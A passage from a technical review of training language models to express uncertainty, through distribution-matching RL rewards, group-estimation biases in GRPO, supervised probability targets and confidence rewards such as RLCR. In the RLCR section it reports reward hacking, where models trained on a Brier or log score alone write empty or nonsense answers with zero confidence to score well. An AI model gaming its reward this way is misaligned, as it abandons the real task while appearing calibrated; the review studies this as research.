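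Their experiments with language models have the opposite aim. The model answers a question and a paraphrase of it, and each rollout that matches the most common answer across both gets a reward of 1. They also considered using the average of the two answer distributions as the target, but rejected it because averaging increases entropy. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of three small models on GSM8K by 3.2 to 7.8 points and hardly changed their TriviaQA scores. A version that rewards similarity between texts raised TriviaQA scores by 2.4 to 13.5 points. These results support the method as a way to improve answers, but the experiments didn't test targeted exploration or measure calibration.

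A sequel, *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Zhong, 2026), extends the game to a wider family of divergences, mainly because small groups give biased estimates of logarithmic rewards.

### Five languages and two targets

Meta's researchers tested all four rewards in *MaD-RL* on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Every task had five categories and two possible target distributions. The uniform target gave each category a probability of 20%, and the peaked target gave three categories a probability of one third each and the other two zero.

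The first task involved no reasoning. A prompt might ask for one of the five oceans, and every option was right. The peaked target excluded the first two options in alphabetical order, a rule the model had to learn from its rewards. On new topics, forward KL fitted both targets best and squared error worst. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the uniform target was 0.047 after training with forward KL and 0.090 with squared error. Zero is a perfect match and 0.69 is the maximum, but with 32 samples even a perfect policy would average 0.017. Training toward the peaked target generalised badly. With forward KL, the divergence was 0.020 on the training topics but 0.147 on new ones. When the prompt no longer listed the options, between 10% and 24% of answers fell outside the valid set.

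The other tasks combined a target distribution with a correctness reward. The model solved GSM8K and MATH problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and CodeContests programming problems in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. By default, it used English or Python almost every time, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages. In the main runs, correctness made up 55% to 90% of the reward's weight.

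Training on correctness alone collapsed the mix of languages, moving the policy toward Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests. Every run with a uniform target ended closer to uniform than the best correctness-only run. The table compares single-sample accuracy (pass@1) and divergence from the peaked target. The accuracy ranges cover all four rewards and both targets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy with a target | Divergence, squared error | Divergence, reverse KL |
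| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.0218 | 0.0064 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.0291 | 0.0065 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.0949 | 0.0059 |

Adding a target therefore lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 points compared with correctness-only training. Some of that drop probably comes from using languages in which the model is weaker. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model got 46.5% of its C++ solutions right but only 15.1% of its Go solutions. The researchers say they can't isolate this effect, because each policy also chooses which problems to solve in which language.

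Reverse KL fit the peaked target best on all three datasets, whereas forward KL had done best on the first task. The experiments don't explain the reversal. Squared error was weakest on the peaked targets throughout, as expected from a penalty that becomes small once an excluded language is rare. In some runs, the share of a language that was supposed to be kept also fell below 2%. As with c − p, the reward can't directly bring back a language that the policy no longer samples.

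These results show control over a visible feature of the response, but they don't show that output spread tracks the chance of error. A policy could match the uniform target perfectly by giving the same wrong answer in five languages, each a fifth of the time, with zero spread over answer classes. The mathematics and programming figures don't even establish variety on a single question, since they pool 800 completions, four for each of 200 problems. A policy that always used Hindi for one problem and French for the next could score just as well if the totals balanced.

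### Supervised training on probabilities or on draws

If the whole target distribution is known, the trainer can also teach it to the model without reinforcement learning. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, using prompts that ask for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and width. They compared two methods for training controlled stochasticity, the ability to produce randomness in requested proportions.

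The soft-target method converts the distribution over complete numbers into probabilities for each token. Suppose the target is 7 with probability 0.5, 12 with 0.3 and 15 with 0.2, and the model writes one digit at a time. The first digit should be 7 half the time and 1 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. Training minimises the forward KL divergence at each step.

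The hard-target method draws numbers from the target distribution and trains on them as ordinary text, using the same log loss as pretraining. Unlike in pretraining, the same prompt appears with a different number each time, so a model that memorises the prompt still has to keep its answers spread out. Both methods have the same optimum, but single draws carry less information, and the hard-target runs used about ten times as many updates.

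Baldelli and colleagues trained twelve models, from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. They measured error as the distance between a model's sorted samples and the corresponding positions in the target distribution, relative to the target's width. Training typically cut this error by a factor of two to four, both on new families and on new parameter settings. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable when given equal numbers of updates.

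The training also affected requests that mention no distribution. Across 102 prompts for a random city, animal, food and the like, soft targets raised Qwen3-14B's share of distinct answers from 11% to 49%. The share rose for nine of the twelve models and fell for both Llama models and the smallest Qwen. After training, GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct responses on a novelty benchmark, but its score for useful variety fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

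The clearest drawback was lower accuracy on GSM8K. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, without reasoning, may shift models toward short answers. They tested accuracy with greedy decoding, which can't reveal whether the training also scattered samples on questions with one right answer. Such scatter would be a serious problem for anyone who uses spread as a sign that the model is unsure.

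Arabi and colleagues found a larger drop in benchmark scores when they used supervised training as a baseline for their reinforcement learning method, which rewards each rollout with twice t − p. Supervised training on target probabilities lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 58.4% to 48.2%, and its score on an instruction-following test from 51.2% to 28.1%. Reinforcement learning left both scores almost unchanged. Supervised training was more accurate on new parameter settings of familiar distributions, but reinforcement learning was slightly better on new families of distributions.

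Baldelli and colleagues explicitly define "calibration" as matching a requested distribution rather than knowing how likely an answer is to be wrong. Their paper's title is easy to misread on this point.

### A teacher's probabilities after reasoning

*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) uses targets that are closer to beliefs. The student model chooses among listed options in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. The teacher can answer the same questions directly or after reasoning. If the teacher's direct confidence is at least 0.8, its direct probabilities become the target. Otherwise, the target is the average of its direct probabilities and its probabilities after reasoning.

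Suppose the teacher's direct probabilities for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and reasoning changes them to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The averages are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The loss puts a weight of 0.7 on matching these averages and 0.3 on the log score for the known correct answer. If B is correct, the student's combined target is about 0.53, 0.43 and 0.04.

A target with several nonzero probabilities addresses the problem that each training question has only one right answer. If the right answer is B but the target gives A a probability of about one half, a student that memorises the question learns to answer A about half the time instead of becoming certain of B. The teacher that supplies the target may also know more than the student. If the student can't tell a hundred questions apart but the teacher can, the teacher might be certain of each answer. The student then learns the average of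 the teacher's answers, which is the correct belief given what the student knows. But if the student memorises the questions, it copies a certainty that its own knowledge doesn't support.

The 27-billion-parameter student was well calibrated on a public leaderboard's hidden questions, with an average confidence of 82.6%, an accuracy of 81.5% and an ECE of 0.020. Its ECE was higher on knowledge questions, at 0.075. The smaller models learned from the largest one's probabilities, but their ECE ranged from 0.017 with 9 billion parameters to 0.076 with 0.8 billion, so copying probabilities from a well-calibrated model doesn't guarantee good calibration.

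It is also unclear how much the soft targets contributed. When Allahyar and colleagues replaced right-answer labels with soft targets in an otherwise identical run, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.2%, which is within the variation between runs. They didn't report calibration for that comparison. The last stage of training combined the log probabilities of several teachers, using weights fitted to known answers for each type of task. With a single teacher, this would be the same as fitting a temperature. The targets therefore already included a correction of this kind, although the researchers applied none after training.

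The student outputs its option probabilities directly instead of sampling text. Sampling an option from those probabilities would give calibrated output spread on such questions, so this is the most relevant result here for tracking error. It is still unknown whether the same training would work for free-text answers.

### Where a target for uncertainty could come from

The reward formulas work for any target, so the hard part is finding one that represents the model's uncertainty. The table lists five possible sources for this target.

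| Source | Tested as a training target? | What the tests measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chances | Yes, by Arabi and colleagues and Baldelli and colleagues | Match to coins, urns and named distributions |
| Survey frequencies | Yes, by Arabi and colleagues | Match to how groups of people answered |
| A teacher's probabilities | Yes, by Allahyar and colleagues, for listed options | Accuracy and calibration |
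| Outcomes of similar questions | Partly, for listed options and random environments | Effect not isolated |
| The model's own belief | Only for an "I don't know" option, by Allahyar and colleagues | Effect not isolated |

*Known chances* are the easiest to obtain but the least informative about error. A prompt about a biased coin includes the probability, so the model only has to act on it, but a trivia question doesn't include one.

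*Survey frequencies* are harder to match when the model has to infer them. Arabi and colleagues trained on prompts that stated how people in a given country had answered an opinion question, along with prompts about drawing balls from urns. The test prompts left out the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the country or the urn's contents. Training still eliminated 56% to 69% of the error beyond sampling noise. This suggests that a model can learn to sample from a distribution it has to supply itself, which probability matching also requires. But the share of people who give an answer isn't the chance that the answer is right. If 40% of a population believes a myth, a policy that matches the survey will repeat the myth 40% of the time.

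*Outcomes of similar questions* come closest to the definition of belief as a proportion over questions that the model can't tell apart. Some tasks supply these proportions directly because the same situation recurs with different results. In trivia, one question's answer is rarely a candidate for another, so a trainer would have to group questions by confidence instead. Suppose the top answer is right 70% of the time on questions where it gets 90% of the samples. The target for each of these questions could then give the top answer 70% and raise the other answers' combined share from 10% to 30%. This would correct the average overconfidence of the top answer, but it wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the group or determine how to divide the other 30%. Nobody seems to have trained free-text samples toward such a target.

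The model's own belief would be the most direct source of a target distribution, if the model could write it out. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prompts a model for fewer than five candidate answers, always including "None of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1. This distribution is nearly a complete target, but a trainer would still have to decide what the policy should answer in the "None of the above" cases. The paper uses the prompt to estimate confidence, not to train the model.

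Whether such a list is a faithful record depends on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its responses and checks how well a single stated probability can replace it. The stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other responses for the best models, but much less for weak ones. Arabi and colleagues saw the same weakness in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. It could usually name a distribution and its parameters correctly, but when it wrote out the probabilities, it typically put 71% of the total on the wrong outcomes.

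A model's stated probabilities can accurately reflect its beliefs and still be overconfident, and training its samples to match them would copy the overconfidence. Allahyar and colleagues used the student model's own confidence before training to decide when it should choose "I don't know", because a teacher model's uncertainty differs from the student's. They don't report how much this contributed. To find out whether the idea works for free text, a trainer could first correct the stated probabilities using questions with known answers, then train the samples to match them. The trainer could then check whether answers that make up 70% of the samples on new questions are right 70% of the time.

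## How small groups of samples distort these rewards

The derivations so far treat p, the policy's probability of giving an answer, as known. But trainers usually estimate it by counting answers in a group of perhaps 8 to 64 rollouts. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and often divides by the standard deviation. Each of these steps can change what the policy learns, usually by pushing it toward overconfidence.

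### One score for the whole group

Suppose a trainer scores a group of rollouts by comparing its answer frequencies with the target, then gives every rollout that score. Each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and GRPO provides no training signal. Arabi and colleagues tried this in a ten-step pilot, and the gradient was zero at every step.

They then split 256 rollouts for one prompt into four subgroups of 64, scored each subgroup, and subtracted the average of the four scores. This gives a signal, but it is the wrong one because even a perfect policy's frequencies differ slightly from the target in 64 draws, and a policy can sometimes reduce that noise by dropping rare answers. In one of their examples, a common answer has a target of 90% and 64 rare answers share the other 10%. They measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute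 differences between two sets of frequencies. A policy that samples exactly from the target has an average distance of 0.106, while one that always gives the common answer scores better, with a distance of 0.100.

The repair is to score each rollout by its own answer.

### Leaving a rollout out of its own count

The squared-error reward t − p does this, but it needs an estimate of p. If the estimate includes the rollout being scored, each answer counts as evidence of its own frequency. The alternative is *leave-one-out* estimation, which uses only the other rollouts and so gives the agreement rate. Arabi and colleagues call the resulting reward, 2(t − agreement rate), the *witness advantage*. (The name comes from the "witness function", which shows where two distributions differ.)

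The table compares the two estimates for eight rollouts that gave A six times, B once and C once.

| | Each A rollout | The B rollout | The C rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target t | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Frequency, counting the rollout itself | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Reward from that frequency | −0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Agreement rate | 0.714 | 0 | 0 |
| Witness advantage | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

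Counting the rollout itself lowers the reward by 0.07 for each A rollout and by 0.25 for each B or C rollout. The reduction is largest for rare answers, so the policy drifts toward common ones. GAPO and *MaD-RL* both count this way.

### Subtracting the group's mean

Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless for an ordinary reward, because it only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, as *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves. Agreement rewards are different because each rollout's answer changes the other rollouts' rewards. If one more rollout gives the answer A, the agreement rates of the other A rollouts rise and their rewards fall, which lowers the group's mean and raises the new rollout's advantage. This effect is larger for more common answers.

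Arabi and colleagues work out the size of the effect. With the witness advantage and the mean subtracted, the average update is

−((G − 1)/G) · ∇ Σ (p − t)² + (1/G) · ∇ Σ p².

The first term moves the policy toward the target. The second raises the chance that two samples agree, so it concentrates the policy on fewer answers.

The same formula applies to the c − agreement reward, with the belief in place of t, once we average over questions the policy can't tell apart. For beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in A, B and C, the formula gives the following best policies if nothing else constrains the frequencies.

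| Group size | Leaving the rollout out | Counting the rollout itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0.73, 0.28, 0 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 |
| 8 | 0.64, 0.29, 0.06 | 0.69, 0.29, 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.62, 0.30, 0.08 | 0.64, 0.30, 0.07 |
| 64 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.61, 0.30, 0.09 |

With two rollouts, the agreement rates cancel, leaving the plain correctness reward. With eight rollouts, leave-one-out estimation only halves the overconfidence in A. A uniform target is an exception because the concentrating term doesn't move its optimum.

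Arabi and colleagues use groups of 64 and accept the small remaining error. But their algebra also suggests that, for groups of three or more, dividing the number of matching rollouts by G − 2 instead of G − 1 would remove the error entirely. In the eight-rollout example, each A rollout matches five others, so its estimate becomes 5/6 instead of 5/7. The concentrating term then cancels, and the best policy matches the belief. Training with exact option probabilities, as in *SanSi*, avoids this problem because one rollout's answer can't change another's reward.

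### Signs and logarithms

One simple reward gives +1 to answers that appear less often than their target rate and −1 to answers that appear more often. Arabi and colleagues show why this fails for answers that should be rare. In a group of 64, an answer's agreement rate is either zero or at least 1/63, about 0.016. If its target is 0.001, the answer gets +1 when no other rollout matches it and −1 when any does. Before the mean is subtracted, the average reward stays positive until the policy gives the answer about 1.1% of the time, eleven times its target.

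Their experiments confirmed this. On Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes, the median distance to the target ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the witness advantage. On the other training distributions, the medians were close, at 0.151 and 0.132. For questions with one right answer, the sign of c − agreement would be a poor choice even without rare answers. A correct rollout would earn +1 whether its agreement rate was 0.1 or 0.9, so the reward would lose most of what separates it from a correctness reward.

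Logarithmic rewards have a different problem. Estimating an answer's frequency from samples makes its logarithm too low on average. For an answer with a true frequency of 0.1, the error with 16 separate samples is about 0.28, according to an approximation in Mohri and colleagues' sequel, and it grows as the answer gets rarer. They warn that if this logarithm is the reward, training will penalize rare answers.

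The direction of the error changes if the scored rollout is one of the 16. Its answer then has an apparent frequency of at least 1/16, and the logarithm of that frequency is too high by about 0.33 on average. That makes the reverse-KL reward, ln(t/p), too small for rare answers. Excluding the rollout doesn't help, because the logarithm is undefined when no other rollout gives the same answer.

Mohri and colleagues propose two corrections. The first uses rewards that are polynomials in an answer's frequency p, which can be estimated without bias. For example, if X of K separate samples give the answer, X(X − 1)/(K(K − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p². The second keeps the logarithm but looks up a precomputed value for each count, which reduces the error in the update from order 1/K to order 1/K². The squared-error reward needs neither correction because it is linear in p.

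### Results with the witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on biased coins and four other families of distributions. Before this training, the model sampled badly even from distributions it could state correctly. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did no better on new families.

The table reports the median *excess* distance, which is the measured distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The first two rows leave out Zipf distributions. The last three rows, whose prompts state the probabilities, come from the separate urn and survey training. The book-preference task was new to the model.

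| Test prompts | Untrained | Supervised training | Witness advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training distributions | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| Urn draws | 0.33 | not tested | 0.04 |
| Survey answers | 0.26 | not tested | 0.03 |
| Book preferences by group | 0.48 | not tested | 0.15 |

The reward works when the prompt states the target. Rewarding variety with an entropy bonus instead raised the error on the training distributions from 0.477 to 0.663, partly because some targets, such as a heavily biased coin, require less randomness. On new-family targets, the witness advantage removed 36% of the error, compared with 19% for choosing the best temperature separately for each target with the answer known in advance.

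The case against supervised training is weaker than the large drop in its benchmark scores suggests. Arabi and colleagues say they didn't tune that baseline to preserve general ability. It had no KL penalty and used five times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs. They cite earlier work that trained more lightly on the same objective and reported little change on a chat benchmark. Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's MMLU score, by 2.1 points after the urn and survey training.

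The transfer to new families is also hard to interpret. Training on a single geometric distribution removed 33% of the error on the new families, as much as training on fifteen families did. But most of that gain came from two of the five new families, and two others got worse. The single-distribution model also no longer responded to the stated parameter, so some of the transfer may be a general change in how the model generates numbers. The model trained on five families improved on all five new ones when its training prompts had the same format as the test prompts, which is better evidence that it used the description.

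Group size made little visible difference. With 256 rollouts per update, the witness advantage removed 39% of the error on new families in groups of 8, 34% in groups of 64 and 31% in groups of 256, with wide error bars. The remaining errors were much larger than the concentrating term could cause, so this test couldn't have detected the term's effect. Arabi and colleagues didn't train a version that includes each rollout in its own estimate, so the argument for leave-one-out estimation is algebraic. The group-score method didn't reduce the median distance on the non-Zipf training distributions. On new families it removed 25% to 31% of the error, and its error bars overlapped with those of the witness advantage.

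### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards can make a model severely overconfident, even when the reward is a strictly proper score. The models in the paper forecast yes-or-no events, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

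Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22. If it doesn't, they are −0.92, −1.20 and −1.61, which are about 2.4 times as spread out. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation removes this difference in scale, so the larger penalties for overconfidence shrink the most.

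| Forecast | Average advantage, mean subtracted | Average advantage, also divided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.012 | 0.45 |

The division moves the best forecast from the honest one to 0.8, and the distortion grows as the forecasts rise. If forecasts cluster near f, the rewards vary f/(1 − f) times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division has the same effect as multiplying the event's true odds by f/(1 − f). With a true chance of 0.7 and forecasts near 0.7, training pushes the forecasts toward about 0.84. Once they get there, it pushes them higher still. When the true chance is below one half, the forecasts fall toward zero in the same way.

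Bereket and Leskovec saw a similar bias with the Brier score and suspected that other strictly proper scores share it, which they do when forecasts are tightly clustered. An honest forecast f can be optimal only if the score's slope when the event happens, weighted by f, cancels its slope when the event doesn't happen, weighted by 1 − f. For every smooth score, the second slope is therefore f/(1 − f) times as steep as the first.

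The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. The policy chose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99. With the division, its forecasts ended at one extreme or the other in every category, depending on whether the true rate was above one half. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted from laboratory data whether lowering a gene's activity with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a cell. The tests used genes that hadn't appeared in training.

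| | Synthetic: ECE | Synthetic: AUROC | CRISPR: ECE | CRISPR: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without it | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Here AUROC measures how well the forecasts separate "yes" from "no" outcomes. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division, so someone who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem. Two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide, PPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out, were also well calibrated. The CRISPR comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical gap, because the dividing version's validation reward began to fall early in training, but the researchers tested it at the same late point as the others to see where it ended up. Stopping early would probably have given a better model.

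*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to more than two outcomes. The division then gives more weight to outcomes whose occurrence leaves the rewards less varied, which can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. When the team trained a model to search for news and forecast events, the division again worsened the probability scores and barely changed how often the top outcome was right.

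The same fault affects rewards on sampled answers. In the group of six A, one B and one C, the standard deviation of the c − agreement rewards is 0.12 if A is right and 0.58 if B or C is right. Dividing by it therefore gives much more weight to the questions where A is right. Averaged over beliefs of 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C, an A rollout's advantage is −0.08 without the division and +0.14 with it. The division thus makes A more common, although the reward was supposed to make it less common, and leaving the division out fixes this.

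### Answers that no rollout gives

Even a perfectly estimated reward applies only to answers that appear in the group. An answer that the policy gives 1% of the time appears in 8% of groups of eight, 47% of groups of 64 and 92% of groups of 256. An answer given 0.1% of the time appears in 1%, 6% and 23% of these groups, respectively.

A collapsed policy also produces many groups whose rollouts all agree, and these groups provide no training signal. If the policy answers A 97% of the time on the hundred indistinguishable questions, about 78% of its groups of eight will contain only A. The c − agreement reward gives every rollout in such a group 0 if A is right and −1 if it is wrong. Subtracting the group mean turns both rewards into 0, so these groups don't push the policy away from A even on the forty questions where A is wrong.

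A mixed group doesn't directly help an absent answer either. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer, subtracting the mean leaves an absent answer's score unchanged, so its probability changes only because the other scores do. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that if the advantages are bounded, the average size of the update to an answer's score approaches zero as the answer's probability does.

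Forward KL seemed to escape this, because its reward t/p − 1 grows without limit as an answer gets rarer. But if the group's frequencies include the scored rollout, the estimate of p can't fall below 1/G, which caps the reward. The average credit per rollout then works out to

t × (the chance that the answer appears in the group) − p.

For an answer with a target of 20% and a current frequency of 1%, this value is 0.19 with exact probabilities but only 0.02 in groups of 16. The log score's reward has the same limit.

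A collapsed policy may still recover, since a real network shares its parameters across questions and updates for other questions can bring an answer back. Trainers shouldn't count on it, though. They have several ways to keep answers from disappearing:

- **Starting with more spread.** The supervised warm start in *MaD-RL* gave every language an initial share of the samples but did not prevent later collapse. For uncertainty about facts, a base model may be a better starting point than a model already sharpened by reward training, because its samples still contain the alternatives.
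- **Drawing larger groups.** In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, *BroRL* (2025) shows that small groups often make some correct tokens less likely, while very large groups raise them all. But *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) warns that covering the rarest correct answers this way takes a prohibitive number of rollouts. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that the best group size for ordinary correctness rewards is still disputed, with some researchers arguing for just two rollouts. That advice doesn't carry over to agreement rewards, which cancel out in groups of two.
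- **Replaying earlier responses.** A trainer can save responses that once gave a rare answer and train on them again, so the answer no longer has to turn up by chance. For short factual questions, the reference answer could serve the same purpose. Training on it with the log loss raises its probability even if no rollout gave it. For questions that need reasoning, the trainer would also need a chain of reasoning that leads to the answer.

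## Putting the uncertainty in a stated confidence or a list of answers

A policy that samples answers in proportion to its belief is right less often than one that always gives its most likely answer. Stating a confidence avoids this loss of accuracy. In the running example, the policy can answer A every time and add that A has a 60% chance of being right.

### One reward for the answer and the number

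Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what could be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, they earn 0.19 and −0.01.

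If the answer has a chance b of being right, the expected reward is

b − b(1 − q)² − (1 − b)q² = b² − (q − b)².

The last term is zero only when q = b, so an honest report scores highest. Its score is b², which increases with b, so the most likely answer is still the best one to give.

This result depends on the correctness term and the scoring rule. The table gives the expected reward for each answer when the model reports its confidence honestly.

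| Answer | Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier score alone | Correctness plus log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| Deliberate nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model does best by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence, because the nonsense is sure to be wrong and the stated confidence is therefore accurate. Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward alone after first training it for correctness. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

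Adding a correctness reward to the log score doesn't fully solve the problem. Let S(q, c) be the penalty for stating q when the outcome is c, and let λ be the reward for a right answer. Under an honest report, the expected reward rises with b at a rate of

λ − (S(b, 1) − S(b, 0)).

For the Brier score, the difference in brackets is 1 − 2b, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − b)/b), which grows without limit as b approaches zero. With the log score and λ = 1, a real attempt beats nonsense only if its chance of being right is above about 0.65. Doubling λ lowers that threshold to about 0.31, but no finite λ removes it.

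Damani and colleagues confirmed the failure on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to either predict the next draw or answer −1 with zero confidence. Under the log score, it answered −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. Under the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

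On HotpotQA, however, the log-score version did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier version. The incentive to write nonsense therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do so. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of reward hacking on practical datasets.

RLCR has its own, milder weakness. It gives the model little reason to improve on questions it expects to get wrong. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more reward than a wrong one. If the model states 5%, the difference is only 0.1, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward.

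### Accuracy and calibration after RLCR

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and used GRPO with 32 rollouts per question, without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. One model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, the researchers removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both, so the model often had to guess. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, which covered trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

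The model rewarded only for correctness was not trained to state a confidence, so it is an easy baseline to beat. A fairer baseline adds a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
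| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was only slightly better than the classifier, though it needed one model instead of two. Its clearest advantage was in ranking right answers above wrong ones on unfamiliar datasets, but its average calibration error on those datasets was still large, at 0.21. Results on a single dataset can also mislead. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it was always very confident.

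A second model was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. With RLCR, its accuracy on mathematics was 72.7%, against 72.9% with correctness-only training, and its ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26. The classifier had the same ECE and ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. Teaching the model to write better analyses before reinforcement learning also raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78. But it lowered average accuracy on the other datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because the model reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

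The reward affects calibration more than the written analysis does. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113 and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Agreement between the stated numbers

Damani and colleagues also fixed an answer and sampled 16 new analyses of it from the RLCR model. The stated confidence usually changed little between analyses. It varied more when the model solved the whole question again, as it should if some solutions are better than others.

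The researchers then checked whether the model's confidences in different answers to the same question were compatible. If only one answer can be right, a model that gives A a confidence of 0.6 in one sample shouldn't give B 0.8 in another. They averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages, which should total no more than 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though less so than after correctness-only training.

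The test measures whether the stated confidences agree with each other, not whether the answers do. Suppose that out of 100 samples, a policy answers A 97 times, B twice and C once, and states confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for them. It would pass the test perfectly, although its samples would suggest near certainty about A.

Stated confidence adds information about whether an answer is right that answer frequencies don't contain. Across seven datasets, weighting each sampled answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

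### Training the number and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) treats the answer as already written, so the model chooses only the confidence. The reward is a log score, clipped to keep the penalty for a confident mistake finite. If the training doesn't change how the model answers, the model can't raise its reward by writing nonsense, and the reward needs no correctness term.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar restriction with the Brier score. They started from their correctness-only model and applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but little about which answers were right. They suggest that a correctness-only model may be a poor starting point because its outputs have already become less varied.

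Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, also restrict training to the uncertainty statement, but they train it to match the disagreement among 20 responses per question drawn from the original model. This teaches the model to report its output spread in one response, which makes this method the most direct link between the two designs.

The disagreement measure starts with the embedding similarity of each pair of responses. It multiplies that similarity by 0.8 if the two responses give different final answers, because options A and B on a multiple-choice test can have almost identical embeddings. It then computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix and scales it to run from 0, when all the responses are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

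The resulting target isn't a probability of error. If ten responses are identical except that six answer A, three answer B and one answers C, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.17. But if those frequencies match the model's belief, even the most common answer has a 40% chance of being wrong.

The published numbers also don't fit the formula. Separating different answers more strongly should raise the entropy or leave it unchanged. But on MATH-500, the reported average target was 0.19 with full separation and 0.47 with none, so the code may compute something other than the formula.

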